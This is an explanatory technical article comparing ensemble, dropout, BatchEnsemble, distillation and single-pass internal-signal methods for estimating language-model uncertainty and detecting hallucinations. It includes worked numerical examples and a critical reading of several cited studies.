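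Abe and colleagues measured disagreement between ensemble members by the variance of their predictions, which equals the improvement in Brier score from averaging those predictions. Suppose two members predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5), and the first outcome occurs. Their Brier scores average 0.26, while their averaged prediction scores 0.18. The improvement of 0.08 equals the variance. A single larger network gained accuracy on largely the same photographs as an ensemble of four small networks, so a larger model may be an alternative to an ensemble.

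This result does not hold for every kind of unfamiliar input. In Malinin and Gales's translation tests, disagreement helped recognise French sentences that total uncertainty missed.

### What five members require

An ensemble of five models needs about five times as much storage as one model, and about five times as much compute to train and run. A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so five take up 70. LoRA ensembles avoid most of the training compute and storage.

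Token-level scores also require all members to process the same text. If one member has generated "a man riding a" and another "a person on a", their next-token probabilities are not comparable. One solution is for one member to generate the text and the other four to score it. Scoring is faster than generating because a model can process all positions of an existing text at once, but it still takes a full pass through each member. Scoring whole answers takes more computation. In Vashurin and colleagues' procedure, every member scores every sampled answer, so five members that each sample ten answers produce 50 answers and 250 scores.

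Closed models, which their developers offer only as an online service, often fail to meet these requirements. Customers can't retrain a model from new random weights without its training data and code. Computing the entropy also requires a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Suppose a service returns only the most likely tokens, which have a total probability of 0.95. If a single token has the remaining 0.05, it adds 0.15 nats to the entropy, but if 50,000 tokens share it equally, they add 0.69. The entropy is then uncertain by 0.54 nats, when the epistemic component may be only 0.10. Customers also can't use a service to score another model's answer if it gives probabilities only for its own output.

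Comparing finished answers avoids these problems. Till and colleagues' consortium entropy needs only text, so it can include closed models, although they tested it on open ones. They used only multiple-choice and mathematics questions, where a program can check whether two answers match. Researchers with several answers from each model could also estimate both components from how often each answer occurs.

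But small samples can exaggerate disagreement between models. If five identical models each give either of two answers with equal probability, and we sample eight responses from each, the estimated epistemic component averages about 0.055 nats instead of zero because the counts differ by chance.

### Cheaper methods

*Monte Carlo dropout* runs one network several times, switching off different random parts each time. Kang and colleagues describe this as approximately sampling from the posterior. A *sub-ensemble*, one of the methods in *probly* (2026), trains several output layers on top of one shared network. *BatchEnsemble* keeps one copy of each weight matrix and rescales its rows and columns differently for each member. *Distillation* trains a smaller model, or one that takes less compute, to imitate an ensemble. Semantic entropy can use several answers from one ordinary model.

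| Method | What the members share | Main cost | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | Training data and network design | Several complete models | Disagreement between separate solutions |
| Monte Carlo dropout | All trained weights | Several passes through one model | Disagreement close to one solution |
| Sub-ensemble | Everything except the output layer | Several output layers | Disagreement about how to use the same internal representation |
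| BatchEnsemble | Weight matrices before rescaling | A few more weights and one pass per member | Disagreement, sometimes very small |
| Distillation into one averaged prediction | No separate members remain | Training the ensemble and then the new model | Total uncertainty only |
| Semantic entropy from one model | No separate members | Several generated answers | Spread of meanings, whatever its cause |

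Dropout had mixed results in the translation tests by Guerreiro and colleagues and by Sarti and colleagues, and neither study compared it with a deep ensemble.

BatchEnsemble gives member m the weights

Wₘ = W ∘ (rₘsₘᵀ)

where W is the shared matrix, rₘ and sₘ are lists of scaling factors, and ∘ multiplies matching entries. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, five members need only 40,960 extra numbers, an increase of 0.24%. This saves memory but little arithmetic. Each member still has to send its own rescaled input through the shared matrix, although all five can do so in one batch.

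BatchEnsemble rescales whole rows and columns, which limits how its members can differ. If two members agree on three nonzero weights in a 2 × 2 matrix, they must also agree on the fourth. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) proves that BatchEnsemble can reach only a vanishingly small fraction of the weight combinations available to a deep ensemble. The proof alone is weak evidence against the method, because the same is true of other methods with fewer parameters than a deep ensemble, and a small set of weight combinations could still produce varied predictions.

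Their experiments are more informative. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and used photographs of house numbers as unfamiliar inputs. In the table, disagreement is the average epistemic component.

| Method | Disagreement, familiar photographs | Disagreement, house numbers | AUROC for recognising house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.277 | 0.924 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.022 | 0.122 | 0.884 |
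| BatchEnsemble | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.888 |
| Single network | – | – | 0.893 |

BatchEnsemble's members hardly disagree, and its AUROC is about the same as a single network's. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) attributes this to the members' individual changes, which are so small that the training signal for the shared weights overwhelms them.

But disagreement could still rank inputs well even when it is low. BatchEnsemble's disagreement was five times as high for house numbers as for familiar photographs, compared with 5.5 times for dropout and 7.5 times for the deep ensemble. The AUROCs don't show how well disagreement alone ranks inputs, because they are also based on something else, as even the single network has an AUROC.

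Zamyatin and colleagues used fairly small networks and short training, and did not test Transformers. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) reports that BatchEnsemble closely matched or surpassed deep ensembles on tabular data and time series. The scaling factors' starting values may also matter. *probly* draws them from a normal distribution with mean 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 0.1 for ImageNet. Each weight's multiplier therefore starts with a standard deviation of 0.75 for CIFAR-10 and 0.14 for ImageNet.

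### BatchEnsemble for a language model

In *Hallucination Detection in LLMs*, Arteaga, Schön and Pielawski (2024) applied BatchEnsemble to Mistral-7B. They fine-tuned the shared weights with a LoRA adapter and gave each of the four ensemble members its own random scaling factors. Training and inference needed only one graphics card. They then trained classifiers to predict hallucinations from the uncertainty scores and tested them on about 1,000 answers per task. The table gives the accuracy of the best classifier for each method.

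| Source of uncertainty scores | Questions the passage can't answer | Multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|
| BatchEnsemble, four members | 97.8% | 68.0% |
| Four LoRA adapters | 92.5% | 73.9% |
| Four samples from one model | 92.1% | 69.6% |

The 97.8% is less impressive than it looks. None of the test questions in that column had an answer in the passage, and every output except "I don't know" counted as a hallucination. A program that searched for those words would therefore reach 100% without measuring uncertainty.

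On multiple-choice questions, BatchEnsemble and the four samples differ by about one standard error. The adapters do best at detection but answered only 44.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 56.7% for BatchEnsemble, so a user would get better warnings but many more wrong answers.

These results don't show which component of uncertainty was useful. Arteaga and colleagues suggest that aleatoric uncertainty may correspond to faithfulness hallucinations and epistemic uncertainty to factual ones, but conclude that their ensemble's members were not diverse enough to test this.

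### What distillation and sampling lose

Distilling an ensemble into one model reduces the compute needed to run it, but can lose information about how much the members disagree. Suppose two members predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5), and the new model learns only their average. Its total uncertainty is still 0.61 nats, but its output no longer indicates that 0.10 nats came from disagreement. To keep both components, the model would have to learn the separate predictions or an additional output for the disagreement.

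*Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model* (2025) describes two methods for replacing a deep ensemble. In the first, a BatchEnsemble learns from the original ensemble and keeps several members. The second, Latent BatchEnsemble, averages the members' scaling factors to produce a single network that needs only one pass. It requires less compute but has no members to compare. Latent BatchEnsemble is a method for classification, so it provides no direct evidence about generated text.

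Semantic entropy can be computed from one model, without training an ensemble, and it is a serious alternative for detecting errors. But it can be high either because the model lacks knowledge or because the question has several valid answers, and it cannot separate the two cases. That distinction matters mainly when deciding whether to collect more training data.

### Signals from a single pass

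Other detectors examine a model's internal state while it writes an answer. *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano, 2026) uses models with *mixture-of-experts* layers. In each of these layers, a router selects a few small networks, called experts, for each token, and the layer adds up their outputs. OLMoE, for example, has 64 experts per layer and uses eight for each token.

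The InnerExpert detector records how evenly the router spreads its probabilities, how similar the selected experts' outputs are, and how often the model has used each expert so far in the text. It combines these signals with others from attention and the model's internal states. A trained classifier then gives each token a hallucination score, and the answer's score is the highest token score.

Fonseca and colleagues trained the classifier on news questions from 2024 and 2025, with labels from another language model, GLM-5.1. They tested it on news questions from 2026 and on four other datasets. The best token-level AUROC was 0.76. The table gives average AUROCs for whole answers and the time each method took on Gemma 4. Ordinary generation on that model took 3.8 seconds per 100 tokens.

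| Score | OLMoE | Gemma 4 | Seconds per 100 tokens, Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| InnerExpert | 0.88 | 0.91 | 9.4 |
| HaluNet, another trained classifier | 0.85 | 0.90 | 4.1 |
| Semantic entropy, five samples | 0.77 | 0.58 | 21.9 |
| Router entropy alone | 0.57 | 0.33 | 7.7 |
| Expert similarity alone | 0.40 | 0.72 | 7.7 |

InnerExpert needs only one pass, but generation on Gemma 4 takes about two and a half times as long when it collects its signals. It also needs access to each expert's output, so it can't be used with models available only through an online service.

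Fonseca and colleagues use routing signals as proxies for epistemic uncertainty, partly because earlier work on images found that disagreement between experts behaves like disagreement within an ensemble. But ensemble members each make a complete prediction for the same task, while the experts in a language model divide up the work. Their outputs may differ because they specialise, even when the model's epistemic uncertainty is low.

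The individual signals give little support to the epistemic explanation. On Gemma 4, router entropy was usually lower for hallucinated answers, although it is supposed to be higher when the model lacks knowledge. Expert similarity was informative on only one of the two models.

A classifier trained on hallucination labels can use any difference between hallucinated and non-hallucinated answers, whether or not it reflects the model's ignorance. Fonseca and colleagues generated two answers to each training question, one with a passage of evidence in the prompt and one without. Gemma 4 hallucinated in 13% of the answers with evidence and 85% of those without it. A detector that recognised only whether the prompt contained evidence would therefore have an AUROC of 0.86 on the training answers.

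The paper's dataset counts show that the tests contain a similar mixture of answers with and without evidence. Part of InnerExpert's 0.91 may therefore come from detecting whether evidence is present, and separate results for the two groups would show how much. Even a high AUROC within each group would not show that the classifier detects epistemic uncertainty, because it could still be using the topic or length of the answer.

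*Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (van Dijk, 2026) uses only attention, the weights a model gives to earlier tokens. For each attention head, it measures the KL divergence between these weights and an even spread over T tokens:

KL(A‖uniform) = log T − H(A)

With four tokens and attention weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the divergence is 1.39 − 0.94 = 0.45 nats. If all four weights are 0.25, the divergence is zero. The formula resembles the one for the epistemic component, but it compares attention with a uniform distribution instead of comparing ensemble members with their average.

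A logistic regression trained on correct and incorrect answers combines the heads' average divergences into one score. Across three models, its AUROC was 0.84 to 0.85 on TriviaQA and 0.77 to 0.95 on school mathematics. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several steps, it scored 0.78 with Mistral-7B, against 0.70 for semantic entropy. This comparison is approximate because the semantic entropy result comes from another paper. Unlike the regression, semantic entropy needs no labelled answers for training.

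Van Dijk suggests that missing knowledge makes attention diffuse, but that hallucinations can also arise when attention concentrates on misleading tokens. Errors could therefore occur with either low or high divergence. The regression learns from the labels which pattern to use, so its success doesn't establish either explanation.

### Five models or five samples

Suppose a system is limited to five answers per question. It could get all five from one model or one from each of five models. The better choice depends on how the models make mistakes.

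If a model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that five samples will all repeat it. Five separately trained models would expose the error if their most likely answers differed, but not if they all shared the same wrong one. If each model spreads its probability over many answers, five samples from one model are enough to reveal the uncertainty.

The earlier mixture of errors gives a rough estimate of the benefit. Suppose correct answers are always consistent, both within and between models. Suppose also that for a share d of errors, each model repeats its own answer but the models disagree with each other. Using five models then raises the AUROC by d/2, which is 0.10 if d is 20% but only 0.02 if d is 4%.

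Published comparisons of ensembles with single models, using equal numbers of answers, have produced conflicting results. In Till and colleagues' tests, well-matched teams of different language models usually had a higher AUROC than their best member, and so did 81% of 1,580 teams chosen only for high average ability. In Taparia and colleagues' general-knowledge tests, five answers from five adapters were much less informative than five from one model. Arteaga and colleagues' tests of four-member ensembles had mixed results.

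These studies equalise the number of answers but not the total compute, which also includes training. Till and colleagues used models that already existed, so they had no training cost to count. A developer who has to train four more members could spend the same compute on extra samples from the first model. If training one member costs as much as generating T answers, and the system will answer Q questions, the extra samples per question are

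4T/Q

With T at 100,000 and Q at 10,000, this is 40, so a fair test compares five models with 45 samples. With a million questions, it is 0.4, and five samples use nearly as much compute as five models. The same compute could also train a larger single model, and Abe and colleagues' results suggest that one is worth including in the test.

One answer from each of five models gives an estimate of total uncertainty, but it can't separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, because a single answer doesn't show how much a model's answers vary. Separating them requires either several answers per model or access to the models' probabilities. Before using five models this way, a developer could sample repeatedly from two existing models on a few hundred questions with known answers. Five models are more likely to be worthwhile if many of the errors occur on questions where each model answers consistently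 but the two disagree.
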